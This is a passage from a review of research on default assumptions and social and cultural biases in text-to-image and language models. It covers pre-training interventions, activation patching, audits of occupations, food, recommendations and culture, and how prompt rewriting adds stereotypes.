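Since the text and its order were otherwise identical, the pronouns must have caused the change. But the replacement removed "he" almost entirely, so the altered text was far from balanced. The experiment shows that late data can push a learned association past neutral, but not how to make it stop at neutral. It also used 21 billion tokens, which is a lot of text even though it is only 7% of the total.

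### From a plain burger to a brand

The closest thing to such an experiment on burgers used far less data. In *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) gave image generators a known bias to check whether their measures detected it. They imagined a marketing agency that wants everyday words to produce branded pictures. For the related *BAGM* (2023), the same researchers had collected about 1,400 pictures of McDonald's burgers, Coca-Cola drinks and Starbucks coffee, and further trained existing models on them so that the product word alone would produce the brand.

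The experiments compared the original versions of four models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0, Kandinsky and DeepFloyd-IF, with mildly and extremely biased versions of each. The burger prompts were 64 captions of real photographs from a public dataset. All the captions contained the word "burger", and none named the chain. A captioning model described each generated picture, and software counted the words in these descriptions. The table compares the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 with its mildly biased version.

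| Word in the descriptions | Original model | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| McDonalds | 0 | 933 |
| Fries | 272 | 164 |
| Table | 99 | 216 |
| Cup | 12 | 209 |
| Restaurant | 2 | 60 |

The original model's burgers often came with fries, but never with branding that the captioning model recognised as McDonald's. Some of the fries may have appeared because the prompts asked for them. After the further training, "McDonalds" was by far the most frequent word in the captions, and cups and restaurants had become much more common. Vice and colleagues report that each brand also dominated the pictures of its product, and that the other models changed similarly, although the milder version of DeepFloyd-IF stayed close to the original.

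The further training also made the models less reliable. Across burgers, coffee and drinks, a classifier judged that 1.1% of the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 pictures failed to match their prompts. This rose to 8.1% in the mildly biased version and 24.2% in the extreme one. In the extreme version, the brands could appear even for unrelated prompts.

The experiment changed the default meaning of "burger" using a set of pictures that is tiny compared with the web collections used to train image generators. But every burger in the set had the same branding, a uniformity far beyond that of any ordinary corpus. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a realistic change would do, such as raising the share of plant-based burgers among the captions from 3% to 10%. Vice and colleagues also didn't record what was in the patties.

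### What post-training changes inside a model

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pre-training. They base this on benchmark scores, which post-training left almost unchanged, and on activation patching, a method for finding which parts of a model's internal activity affect its output.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a vector for every token, called an activation. Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Yahia and colleagues applied it to sentence pairs such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". The procedure has three steps:

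1. In the clean run, software records the activations and the model's preference for "lazy", measured as the log-probability difference between the two sentences.
2. In the corrupted run, the software adds random noise to the vector for "Italy", which makes it harder for the model to tell which country the sentence is about. On average, this reduces the preference.
3. In the patched run, the software repeats the corrupted run but restores the clean activation at one token in one layer.

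The result is the share of the lost preference that the restored activation brings back:

(patched preference − corrupted preference) ÷ (clean preference − corrupted preference).

For gender stereotypes in OLMo 2 1B before post-training, the preference was 0.241 without noise and 0.145 with it. Restoring the first layer's activation for the group word recovered 70% of the drop, bringing the preference to about 0.212. After post-training, the same patch recovered 69%. The pattern across the other layers was also similar before and after post-training, both in OLMo and in small Qwen and Llama models.

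The researchers then patched the clean activation from each model before post-training into the same model after post-training, and vice versa. For the group word in the first layer, the results differed from those of ordinary patching by at most 0.024. The two versions of each model therefore appear to represent these associations in nearly the same way.

However, patching applies only to the part of the preference that the noise removes, and in the gender example 60% remained. Some of that 60% may be unrelated to the group, because a model can give "lazy" a higher probability than "diligent" in a sentence about anybody. The noise may also have left enough information for the model to identify the group word.

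Post-training changed the strength of some preferences. Yahia and colleagues made nine comparisons, covering gender, race and profession in three models. Only three comparisons showed statistically significant changes, and in all three stereotyping increased by 8% to 14%.

### Whether debiasing must happen in pre-training

These results are good evidence that ordinary post-training doesn't remove stereotypes as a side effect. Yahia and colleagues didn't test deliberate efforts to remove them after pre-training, so such efforts might still work. None of their 25 pre-training recipes was an effective remedy. The most successful one lowered the CrowS-Pairs score to 52.0% but left the StereoSet score at 60.0%.

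Post-training can also change defaults that tests using sentence pairs don't detect. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had successive checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B write stories about people in 15 occupations without stating their gender. After each of the three stages of post-training, the odds that a character was female were 2.31, 2.77 and 3.14 times the odds for the pre-trained model. At 3.14 times the odds, an occupation whose characters were 40% female before post-training would end with 68%, and one that started with 5% would end with 14%.

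Some of the first increase may come from the prompts, since the pre-trained model can't follow instructions and needed a prompt with different wording. The rise is hard to explain from word counts. In the data for the first stage, feminine words were only 7.7% more common than masculine ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men.

The ranking of occupations by share of women changed much less than the overall share. Carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to be women, so Gadhia and colleagues conclude that the stereotypes of the pre-trained model persist. This helps reconcile their results with those of Yahia and colleagues. If a model becomes more likely to write "she" for every job, its answers become more stereotyped for nurses and less so for mechanics. Its score on a benchmark that averages the two may hardly change, even though the doctors in its stories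 are women much more often.

Methods that target bias directly can also lower the benchmark scores. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and Liu (2026) further trained small pre-trained models on gender-swapped text, which reduced gender bias without harming their language ability. *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026) proposes a method that acts only while the model is generating text, without changing its parameters.

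Defenders of the pre-training view can point to studies cited by Trhlik and colleagues, in which later debiasing hid a bias from simple tests but more sensitive tests still found it. An association that survives inside a model can reappear when a prompt is worded in a way the developers didn't expect, and balancing the corpus from the start might prevent it from forming. That is a good reason to intervene early when developers can afford to, but it doesn't show that early intervention is necessary. The late pronoun swap in Pythia and the branded burgers are both evidence against that claim. For a default such as the patty in a burger, changing what the model usually produces may be enough.

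### From small models to the largest systems

The experiments that vary the data all used models that are small by today's standards. The largest checkpoints in Yahia and colleagues' work have 13 billion parameters. Some findings probably carry over to larger models. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) examined Pythia models of several sizes and found that their abilities tend to develop after about the same number of training tokens. One of the tasks was choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. If larger models develop the same way, they too will learn common associations early, because doing so improves prediction at any size.

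The size of an effect is less likely to carry over. Swapping pronouns had a bigger effect on the larger Pythia models, and the 410-million-parameter copies of Pythia scored only about 51% on CrowS-Pairs, which leaves little bias to remove. Leading commercial systems also go through post-training that outsiders can't inspect, and some rewrite the user's prompt before producing a picture. A result from a 1-billion-parameter model that scores plain sentences can't be used to predict what such a system will draw for "a burger".

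Stereotype benchmarks also leave out most defaults. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024) tested 28 language models on sentences that contain no words with strong gender associations and could equally well refer to a man or a woman. In the paper's examples, most of the models favoured one gender. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet would miss this preference because it matches no stereotype, and they contain nothing about burger patties for the same reason. Researchers could easily use OLMo 2's public checkpoints to find out when "beef" becomes the likely word in a burger recipe, and whether post-training changes that.

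## Evidence from auditing the pictures and text of finished models

Retraining a model can show what causes a default, but researchers can afford it only for small models. Auditing a finished model gives them much less control, but they can do it without seeing the training data. They send short prompts to systems that people actually use and record the results. Companies replace models quickly, and most of the audits below tested versions that are no longer the latest.

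### Rooms, doors and cars

For *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of household objects from plain prompts such as "a photo of a kitchen". They also generated sets with "in North America", "in Asia" or "in Africa" added to the prompt. They used CLIP to turn every picture into a vector, averaged the vectors for each continent, and checked which average was closest to each picture from the plain prompt. The North American average was closest for 100% of the backyards, 99% of the front doors and armchairs, and 96% of the kitchens.

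These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The test offered only three continents, so a kitchen that looked German would probably count as North American. The averages also came from the model's own pictures, and those for Africa showed poverty, so almost any well-kept kitchen would be closer to the North American or Asian average. CLIP, the measuring tool, is also a component of Stable Diffusion, so it shares some of the generator's associations. The word "backyard" favours America too, since British people usually say "garden". The test does show that when the prompt named no place, Stable Diffusion's front door looked much more like its North American door than like its Asian or African one.

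In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) compared pictures from plain prompts with pictures for 12 countries, the two most populous on each of six continents. The pictures showed everyday situations, including events, food, clothing and places. For most situations, the plain pictures from DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion were most similar to those for countries such as the United States, Australia and Germany. Those for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea were among the least similar. Germany's position suggests that the default is broadly Western rather than specifically American.

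The prompts said "in Ethiopia" instead of "Ethiopian" because nationality adjectives filled the pictures with flags. Anyone comparing generic burgers with Indian ones would have the same reason to ask for "a burger in India" rather than "an Indian burger".

The audit by Choi and colleagues covers more recent models, including GPT Image-1, Imagen 4 and FLUX.2 Pro. The products were cars, laptops, backpacks, cups, teddy bears, sofas, toasters and clocks. The table gives the average divergence between the plain prompt and the prompt for each group, so a lower score means a closer match.

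| Group named in the prompt | Divergence from the plain prompt |
|---|---|
| Middle-aged people | 0.222 |
| White people | 0.234 |
| Men | 0.266 |
| Asian people | 0.269 |
| Young adults | 0.270 |
| Black people | 0.284 |
| Latinx people | 0.291 |
| Women | 0.295 |
| Elderly people | 0.302 |

The prompts excluded people from the pictures, so the scores reflect only style, such as the colour of a sofa or the room around it. The evidence for a male default is weaker than the evidence for a middle-aged or white one, because the score for men is barely below those for Asian people and young adults, and it varies between models. In Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion XL, the plain products looked more like the products for men than those for any of the other eight groups, but in FLUX.2 Pro they looked more like the products for women than those for men.

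Naming a group often produced a crude stereotype. Cars for men were mostly sedans, while cars for women were compacts or hatchbacks. Some laptops for women came only in rose gold. Teddy bears for Black people were chocolate brown and backpacks for white people were beige, as if the group's name specified the object's colour.

### People and occupations

DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion both learned from web data, but they had opposite gender defaults when the prompt was "person". Naik and Nushi had people label 50 pictures from each model, and 70% of DALL-E 2's showed men while 66% of Stable Diffusion's showed women. The models shared a racial default, as at least 70% of the pictures from both showed white people.

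Across 43 occupations, the share of women in the pictures roughly followed their real share of American workers, with a correlation of 0.84 for DALL-E 2 and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion. But only eight of DALL-E 2's shares and seven of Stable Diffusion's were within five percentage points of the real ones. The models often exaggerated an existing imbalance. DALL-E 2 drew almost no women as chief executives or computer programmers, and almost all of Stable Diffusion's nurses and housekeepers were women. But Stable Diffusion overrepresented women among pilots and police officers.

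DALL-E 2 drew no Black people for 72% of the occupations, and Stable Diffusion drew none for 37%. Each occupation had 50 pictures, so a count of zero could plausibly occur by chance if the true share were as high as about 7%. If the share were 12%, roughly that of Black people among American workers, a set of 50 pictures would include none only about once in 600 samples.

Bianchi and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion's pictures of cooks and chefs seemed to reverse the facts. In the United States, a larger share of cooks than of chefs identify as white, but most of the model's cooks counted as non-white and most of its chefs as white. Chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks, and the researchers conclude that the model reproduces ideas about prestige as well as existing imbalances. The racial categories may explain part of the reversal. American labour statistics count Hispanic people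 under whichever race they choose, and many choose white. CLIP compared each picture only with average white, Black and Asian faces, so it may have labelled cooks who looked like these people as non-white.

A strong default can override what the user asked for. When Naik and Nushi asked Stable Diffusion for a male receptionist, 53% of the pictures showed women, as did 60% of those for a male administrative assistant. DALL-E 2 made this mistake far less often, showing women in about 5% of the pictures for prompts such as "male childcare worker". A classifier labeled the gender of the people in these pictures, so some of the apparent mistakes may be classification errors. When Bianchi and colleagues asked for a white poor person, most of the faces still had dark skin, sometimes with blue eyes.

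Both image models are now several generations old, and results for newer ones are harder to summarize in one figure. In the 2026 tests by Kim and colleagues, the share of women that FLUX.2 drew in an occupation changed with the guidance scale, so an audit at one setting describes only that setting. Dai and colleagues tested Qwen-Image on thousands of stereotypes of many kinds, so their results can't show whether occupational defaults have weakened since 2023.

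Developers can also change one default and leave others unchanged. OpenAI had taken steps against bias in DALL-E, and Bianchi and colleagues found a range of skin tones and genders in its pictures of occupations. But the happy couples it pictured still looked heterosexual, and household objects still looked North American unless the prompt gave another location. These findings are based on examples from the first page of results rather than counts.

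### Dishes and tableware

Audits of food pictures need judges who know the food. For *The World Wide Recipe*, Magomere, Ishida and colleagues (2024) collected 765 dishes from volunteers around the world, with names in 131 languages. They then used DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate pictures of a selection of dishes from the United States and five African countries. People from each country reviewed the pictures of their own dishes. The table shows how often the reviewers judged a picture to be of the right food.

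| Country | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 76.9% | 83.2% | 41.6% |
| South Africa | 31.9% | 54.1% | 16.4% |
| Kenya | 22.8% | 39.3% | 16.2% |
| Algeria | 5.1% | 28.8% | 9.5% |
| Nigeria | 18.0% | 15.6% | 4.4% |
| Cameroon | 19.0% | 14.6% | 3.0% |

Some of the gap could come from the reviewers, who differed by country and did not apply the same standards. Cameroonian reviewers rated 99.1% of Stable Diffusion's pictures as clear and recognisable, while American reviewers rated only 34.8% of theirs that way. This makes the most subjective results hard to compare, such as how often reviewers called the pictures disturbing (31.5% in Nigeria and 3.1% in the United States). Judging whether a picture shows the right dish is less subjective. Even the Cameroonian reviewers, who were generous about quality, found the right dish in only 3.0% of Stable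 Diffusion's pictures.

When a model failed, it tended to draw a generic soup or stew with assorted vegetables. Reviewers noticed that the models favoured vegetables and vegetarian food for Algerian dishes, because the real cuisine is more varied. A model's default food therefore depends on the words in the prompt and is not always meat. An unfamiliar African name seems to lead to vegetables, while "burger" probably leads to beef.

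Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, describe a more extreme failure in the image generator Midjourney. Unrelated prompts can produce nearly identical pictures, which they call "default images", usually because the model doesn't recognise the words. For example, the prompt "pagpag", the Tagalog name for a dish made from discarded leftovers, can produce a painting of a woman with a cloud covering her face. Unlike a default burger, which fills a gap in the prompt, this picture is unrelated to the prompt. Most Midjourney users rarely see default images, because a single familiar word is often enough to pull the picture towards something recognisable.

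Magomere and colleagues found the clearest stereotypes in the tableware. All three models overused rough clay bowls for African dishes, whether or not people serve them that way, and often added generic "African" patterns. They object that this makes the continent look frozen in the past. American dishes came on modern crockery, and nearly all the pictures included finished wood, such as a serving board, a table or a counter. American reviewers didn't describe the wood as a stereotype. They may not have noticed it, just as people looking at bananas don't mention that they are yellow.

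An automatic check gave a different impression of the plates. A model that answers questions about pictures most often identified the tableware as ceramic, whichever continent the dish came from, but that label could cover both a rustic clay bowl and a white restaurant plate. An audit can miss a default if its categories, or those in the data behind it, are too broad. World Cuisines, a dataset drawn from Wikipedia, has ten entries for Italian stuffed pasta but only one for "pottage", a category that in Nigeria includes at least three distinct dishes. An audit that relied on it couldn't tell whether a model had merged those dishes.

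Another automatic test compared the pictures with descriptive words. Dishes from both Africa and North America were closer to negative words such as "cheap" and "greasy" than to positive ones such as "fancy" and "authentic". This suggests that models can treat American food as normal without portraying it as the best food, or even as appetising.

These results don't show what a model puts in a generic burger. Magomere and colleagues give totals by country, while Naik and Nushi compare unspecified food with food in named countries, and neither study reports separate figures for the patty. An American-looking burger, perhaps on a wooden board, would fit both studies, but the beef patty is still an inference from how people use the word "burger".

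### Films and restaurants

Recommendations are a convenient way to audit text because an auditor can count the model's choices. *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting* (Andre, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 3 12B by having it pick 20 films for a user from a list of 500 highly rated ones. When the prompt gave no information about the user, 91.3% of the picks were Western, meaning mainly from North America, Europe, Australia or New Zealand. The share was 94.0% for "an American" and 91.3% for "a German", but fell to 48.0% for "a Chinese" and 22.0% for "a Japanese".

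The 91.3% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 500 films were Western. If 450 of them were, a model that picked at random would recommend Western films about 90% of the time. If the list contained hardly any African films, that could also explain the 96.0% Western share for "an African", which the paper calls anomalous.

Comparisons between users are more reliable, since every user got the same list. They show that the undescribed user got much the same mix as an American or a German, and that the model could pick plenty of non-Western films when the user's description called for them. A similar comparison suggests that the default user is male. In the smaller Gemma 3 4B, action films made up 35.0% of the picks for an undescribed user, 32.0% for "a male" and 40.5% for "a boy", but only 18.0% for "a female" and 14.8% for "a girl".

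These differences shrink when the prompt contains better evidence. Telling Gemma 3 12B that the user was a fan of action films made its picks for many groups more like its picks for the undescribed user. This fits Abdullah X's surname tests, in which names had little effect alongside full application records.

In *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*, Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues (2026) gave models the names of 100 Indian and 100 American restaurants with each request for 20 suggestions. They wrote the requests in Southern American English, Indian English, or a mixture of Hindi and English, as in "Kahan milta hai tasty food?" With Llama 3.1 70B, the mixed requests produced an average of 5.9 more Indian restaurants than the American English ones, and the Indian English requests produced 3.8 more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b showed no significant difference between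 dialects.

The effect in Llama means that a prompt can contain a clue about a detail it doesn't specify. A user who asks for "a good place to eat" without mentioning a cuisine may get different suggestions depending on how the rest of the sentence is worded. However, rule-based software and ChatGPT produced the different versions of the questions, so the effect might be larger or smaller with questions from real speakers.

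### Recipes, and which animals count as food

In *What Can Large Language Models Do for Sustainable Food?*, Thomas, Yee and colleagues (2025) gave six models 500 pairs of similar recipes from the website Food.com and asked which recipe in each pair users had rated higher. The best model, GPT-4o, was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When a pair contained one vegetarian recipe and one with meat or fish, the models did worse if the vegetarian recipe had the higher rating. They picked the non-vegetarian recipe more often than the real ratings justified, a tendency the paper calls an "omnivore bias".

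This resembles the assumption that a burger contains beef, but it concerns predicting other people's preferences, not writing recipes. The models may have learned that most people eat meat and applied this too broadly. Models also readily remove meat when a prompt gives them a reason. In another test, Thomas and colleagues asked models to revise a 36-item menu so that emissions from customers' choices would fall by 75% while satisfaction stayed the same. The models that produced a usable menu removed all the meat, and diners in a later experiment were less satisfied with the result.

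In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) studied a related moral default, speciesism, which is discrimination based on species. They tested text generation in Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Claude Sonnet model and two GPT models by having each continue phrases about killing, processing or eating an animal. The phrases named the act and the animal but expressed no attitude, so the model had to supply one.

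The models approved of the violence or raised no objection in an average of 59.4% of the continuations about pigs, cows and chickens, but refused or objected in 95% of those about cats, dogs and dolphins. They used euphemisms in 53.8% of the continuations about farmed animals and 22.2% of the others, and justified the violence in 19.4% of the continuations about farmed animals and 0.6% of the others. The models differed widely, with Gemini objecting to 71.1% of the prompts about farmed animals. Each model produced only 45 continuations for each group of animals, but a contrast this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

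The line between the two groups is cultural. It matches ordinary eating habits in Western countries, but some societies eat dogs and many Hindus don't eat cows. If the same pattern holds for recipes, which the study didn't test, a model would probably write one for a beef burger without comment and refuse to write one for a dog burger.

The models appeared less speciesist on questionnaires. On a standard seven-point scale, where higher scores mean more speciesist attitudes, the seven models tested scored between 1.8 and 3.3, compared with an average of about 3.6 for American adults. In a third test, 17 models recognised an average of 86% of 1,003 speciesist statements as speciesist but judged only 34% of them morally wrong. They condemned 49% of the statements about fur and 28% of those about meat. As in Hofmann's study of dialect, models that answered direct questions well did not always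 show the same attitude in their writing.

### Japan, America and the default culture

Much of this evidence points to a Western default, but Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, found a different pattern. They wrote 1,320 questions that named no place, on topics such as family values and traditional dances, and translated them into 23 other languages. They told eight models to choose a place themselves and answer briefly. Another model identified the countries in the answers, with 98% accuracy on a sample.

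The language of the question mattered most. Countries where that language is official accounted for 43% to 78% of answers, depending on the model. Among other countries, Japan came first in five models and the United States in two, and they tied in one. Japan was especially prominent in English, where the eight models mentioned it 2,893 times in 10,560 answers, or about 27 times per hundred. All the countries where English is an official language, including the United States, Britain and India, together accounted for about 31 per hundred.

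This is good evidence against the idea that models default to the West whenever a prompt doesn't specify a place. It is weaker evidence about unstated defaults, because the prompt required the model to name a place. Being told to choose a place encourages a distinctive choice, and writers may often describe Japan's customs as a national culture. They have less reason to label American habits as American, as with jeans in the study by Li and colleagues. A model could pick Japan when told to choose a country and still describe an American kitchen when the prompt doesn't mention one.

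Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, gave creative writing prompts with no cultural cues to three small models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. To identify the culture of a response, they compared the model's internal activity with its activity for statements about each of 22 countries. The closest match was the United States for 33.1% of the responses and the United Kingdom for 26.9%. An even split would give each country 4.5%.

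That method can detect an implied American setting, but it also assigns a country to every response, even those with no cultural content. How it represents each country also depends on the statements, about half of which GPT-4.1 wrote.

The findings of two other studies from 2026 differ on how strong the Western default is. In *DiSCo* (2026), six models chose between options linked to 12 cultures without any information about the user. British options made up 18.2% of the choices and American options 17.0%, each about twice the even share of 8.3%. Options linked to the other ten cultures still made up nearly two-thirds.

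*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) measured how often a model's answer changed when the user added "I am from" and a country. If a model already assumed an American user, naming the United States should rarely change its answer. Yet the United States was never the closest country to any model's default, and it was the furthest for one version each of Qwen and Gemma. The results for single countries are uncertain, and the wording may have affected them. Because people rarely state what a listener already assumes, a model may treat "I am from the US" as a sign that the user wants a specifically American answer.

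*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared personal advice in 840 responses from three leading models with survey data from ten countries. Overall, the advice was more individualist than the survey answers, and the gap was widest for Nigeria. Japan was the only country where the advice was less individualist than people's own answers, which the paper attributes to traditional stereotypes. A model can therefore feature Japan prominently in its answers and still represent Japanese people inaccurately.

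The disagreement makes more sense if models have different cultural defaults in different situations. The language of the prompt strongly affects which country a model names, and when the prompt requires a country, the answer seems more likely to be one with a distinctive reputation. When a prompt asks only for a story, the evidence from small models points to the United States and Britain as the defaults.

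### Comparing pictures with text

The percentages from picture audits look much higher than those from text, but the number of options differs.

| Output | Options | Even share | Most common match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's pictures of kitchens | 3 continents | 33.3% | North America, 96% |
| Choices by six language models | 12 cultures | 8.3% | United Kingdom, 18.2% |
| Creative writing by three small models | 22 countries | 4.5% | United States, 33.1% |

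The kitchen result is a little under three times the even share, while the creative writing result is more than seven times it. The raw figures therefore can't show that pictures have a stronger Western default than text. A fair comparison would use the same subjects, the same list of countries and models of the same age.

Pictures and text also specify different details. A picture of a receptionist normally has to show a skin tone, a hairstyle and an age, whereas a story can leave out all three. Audits of pictures are therefore more likely to find defaults about appearance and setting, and audits of recipes to find defaults about ingredients.

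Counting is easier in text than in pictures, because anyone can look up a film's country of origin, while a person or another model has to judge the cultural style of a kitchen. Text audits have also done more to compare languages. Most of the picture audits here used English prompts, so they may describe only the defaults English speakers receive. In the captions that Basu and colleagues studied, South America's share was much larger in Spanish than in English, which is a good reason to repeat the picture audits in other languages.

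### What outputs can't reveal about causes

The same output can have several causes. If a model draws only male chief executives, it may have learned from unbalanced captions, high guidance may have exaggerated a modest lean, or a second model may have added "businessman" to the prompt. Andre and colleagues attribute Gemma's Western films to a training corpus that is mostly English. That is plausible, but their test would have produced the same result if the list of films were responsible. Jotautaitė and colleagues are more cautious and say they can't tell whether the models' attitudes to animals come from the training text, post-training or both.

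Researchers cannot find the cause of a bias by examining only the finished model. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared stages of training and report that the first clear signs of the regional bias appeared after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and not during pre-training. Researchers who saw only the finished model's answers might easily have blamed the web corpus.

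A model that produces a default may still have learned the alternatives, as *DIMCIM* showed for pictures. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most of the models tested did much better on culturally specific tasks when the prompt named the culture. Khanuja and colleagues got rarer cultural details by directly adjusting their models' internal activity than by naming the country, so the models had learned more than their ordinary answers contained.

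Other failures probably reflect missing knowledge. The image models Magomere and colleagues tested were given the name of the Cameroonian dish and still usually drew the wrong food. More varied sampling might get a lentil burger from a model that usually draws beef, but it would not help with a dish the model had never learned to draw.

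## Defaults added or changed after pre-training

After pre-training, developers usually train the model further on people's judgements and give it standing instructions. They sometimes also have a second model rewrite the user's prompt. Any of these steps can add or change a default. When Urman and colleagues gave Google's Imagen 4 the prompt "a couple", the system first expanded it into a paragraph about a man in a blue linen shirt and a woman in a white sundress, embracing on a beach at sunset. The prompt that reached the image model therefore specified the couple's genders, clothes and surroundings.

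A prompt-rewriting model could also set the default for a burger. If it expanded "a burger" into "a juicy beef burger on a toasted sesame bun", the image model would draw beef because the rewritten prompt specified it, whatever its training images showed.

### What prompt revision adds

Urman and colleagues built a benchmark called WORLDVIEW to test how prompt revision treats different countries. It is based on 280 short English prompts, such as "a living room", with 20 on each of 14 subjects, including housing, work, politics and religion. Researchers from 12 national backgrounds wrote the prompts together to avoid assuming a Western setting. Each prompt has a plain version and 31 versions that name a place and use a language spoken there, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. These 31 versions cover 15 languages, and the full benchmark has 8,960 prompts. Food is not one of the 14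 subjects, so there are no prompts about burgers.

The researchers sent the prompts to DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. Users typically can't turn off prompt revision, and the web versions don't show them the revised prompt. The researchers collected the revised prompts through the companies' programming interfaces, where developers can see them. They had planned to test xAI's system too, but the company stopped returning revised prompts.

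The markedness score measures distance from a system's unmarked default. The United States scored lowest in all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom at 0.24 to 0.35. Finnish prompts about Finland scored highest, reaching 0.47 in DALL-E 3, with countries in the Middle East and North Africa close behind. The full rankings were only moderately similar across the three systems, though the top of the ranking was the same.

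The flattening score, the average of prevalence and spread, was highest for Switzerland and Finland. All three Swiss versions scored above 0.48, and Swedish prompts about Finland reached 0.55 in GPT-Image. Finland's distinctive words included "snow", "pine" and "birch", even for prompts about advertising or politics. Switzerland's included "alps", "chalet" and "fondue", and Egypt's included "pyramid", "sphinx" and "pharaonic". DALL-E 3 revised the prompt "a person doing sports in Egypt" to describe someone running beside the Nile with the pyramids in the background. It added the Sydney Opera House and a koala to a prompt about an opposition politician in Australia.

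Switzerland and Finland had the highest scores, but they don't strictly meet Urman and colleagues' definition of flattening, which requires both high prevalence and high spread. Only 15% to 22% of the added words were distinctive, so prevalence was low, although spread was high, with at least one of the top ten words in 77% to 96% of the prompts. The top ten also include fairly neutral words such as "lake", "nordic" and "village", which would raise the spread without stereotyping anybody. The examples are better evidence than the scores, because a koala has no obvious connection with opposition politics.

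Naming the United States also produced stereotypes. Its distinctive words in DALL-E 3 included "eagle", "picket" and "baseball". But its average flattening score was among the lowest, along with those of Germany and Romania.

### Whether the rewriting causes the stereotypes

A picture of a Finnish lawyer in the snow doesn't show whether the revised prompt or the image model added the snow. In the three commercial systems, 33% to 46% of the distinctive features of a country's pictures were already distinctive in its revised prompts. The image model could still have added those features on its own if it had learned the same stereotypes as the model that revised the prompts.

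To separate them, Urman and colleagues used two open image models that have no revision step, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2 Dev. They gave each model the original prompts and then the versions that GPT-Image had revised, keeping all other settings the same. A third model described the pictures, and the researchers calculated the scores from these descriptions. They limited the main test to English prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India so that translation could not affect the result.

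Revision raised the average flattening score from 0.75 to 0.86 in SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 in FLUX.2. These figures aren't comparable with the scores for text, because the researchers seem to have added two shares together in the picture test instead of averaging them. One picture score is 1.29, and an average of two shares can't be more than 1. The scores behind these averages also differ greatly between countries.

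| Country | Rise in flattening, SDXL | Rise in flattening, FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 33.7% | 51.5% |
| Australia | 22.5% | 9.2% |
| India | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| United States | 6.6% | 1.2% |

The United Kingdom alone accounts for about half of the overall rise in SDXL and four-fifths of it in FLUX.2. The share of descriptions of FLUX.2's British pictures that mentioned a Union Jack rose from 12% with the original prompts to 40% with the revised ones. The share of its Australian pictures with deserts rose from zero to 14%.

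The two sets of pictures differed only in their prompts, so the revision must have caused these changes. The American results are evidence against the alternative explanation that any longer, more detailed prompt would give the describing model more to mention, because GPT-Image expanded those prompts too and the flattening score hardly moved.

India is a partial exception. Both image models drew bindis, dhotis and curry from the original prompts, so they had already learned stereotypes of India. Revising the prompts added others, such as marigolds and the Taj Mahal. Removing the revision step would make these models' British pictures much less stereotyped, but their Indian pictures only a little less.

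The main test covers only four countries and one revision model, GPT-5.4 nano. A smaller follow-up on Switzerland compared prompts in German, French or Italian with English ones, and then with revised English ones. Changing the language mostly altered words with no cultural content, such as "billboard", while revision added fondue and lederhosen, though lederhosen are more typical of Bavaria and Austria. This suggests that the effect isn't limited to English-speaking countries, but Switzerland is only one case.

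The revision model is a pre-trained language model, so the chalets and pyramids it adds probably also come from training data, though not necessarily the data the image model learned from. A company's instructions might also encourage it to add such local details. Urman and colleagues couldn't inspect this step in DALL-E 3 or Imagen.

### Instructions the user doesn't see

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's prompt. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, studied its effect on image models that use a language model to interpret prompts. Often, the language model turns the instructions and the user's words into vectors that guide the image model directly, without writing out a new prompt.

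The researchers wrote 1,024 prompts at four levels of detail. The simplest named an occupation ("a botanist"), and the next two added a personal attribute ("an Asian botanist") and then an activity. For the fourth level, a language model expanded the occupation into a long description. Eight image models drew ten pictures for each prompt. The bias score, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how far the people in the pictures are from an even split by gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, leaving out anything the prompt specified.

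The four models that interpret prompts with a language model followed the prompts more closely than the four that use a simpler text encoder, but they were more biased on average. Specifying one attribute made the others less varied. For example, "a female civil engineer" often produced images of white women with blonde hair.

This comparison can't show that the language models are responsible, because the eight systems also differ in their training data and design. The ranking isn't firm either. When GPT-4o judged the pictures, FLUX.1 Kontext, which has a simpler encoder, was more biased (0.886) than SANA1.5 (0.859), which uses a language model.

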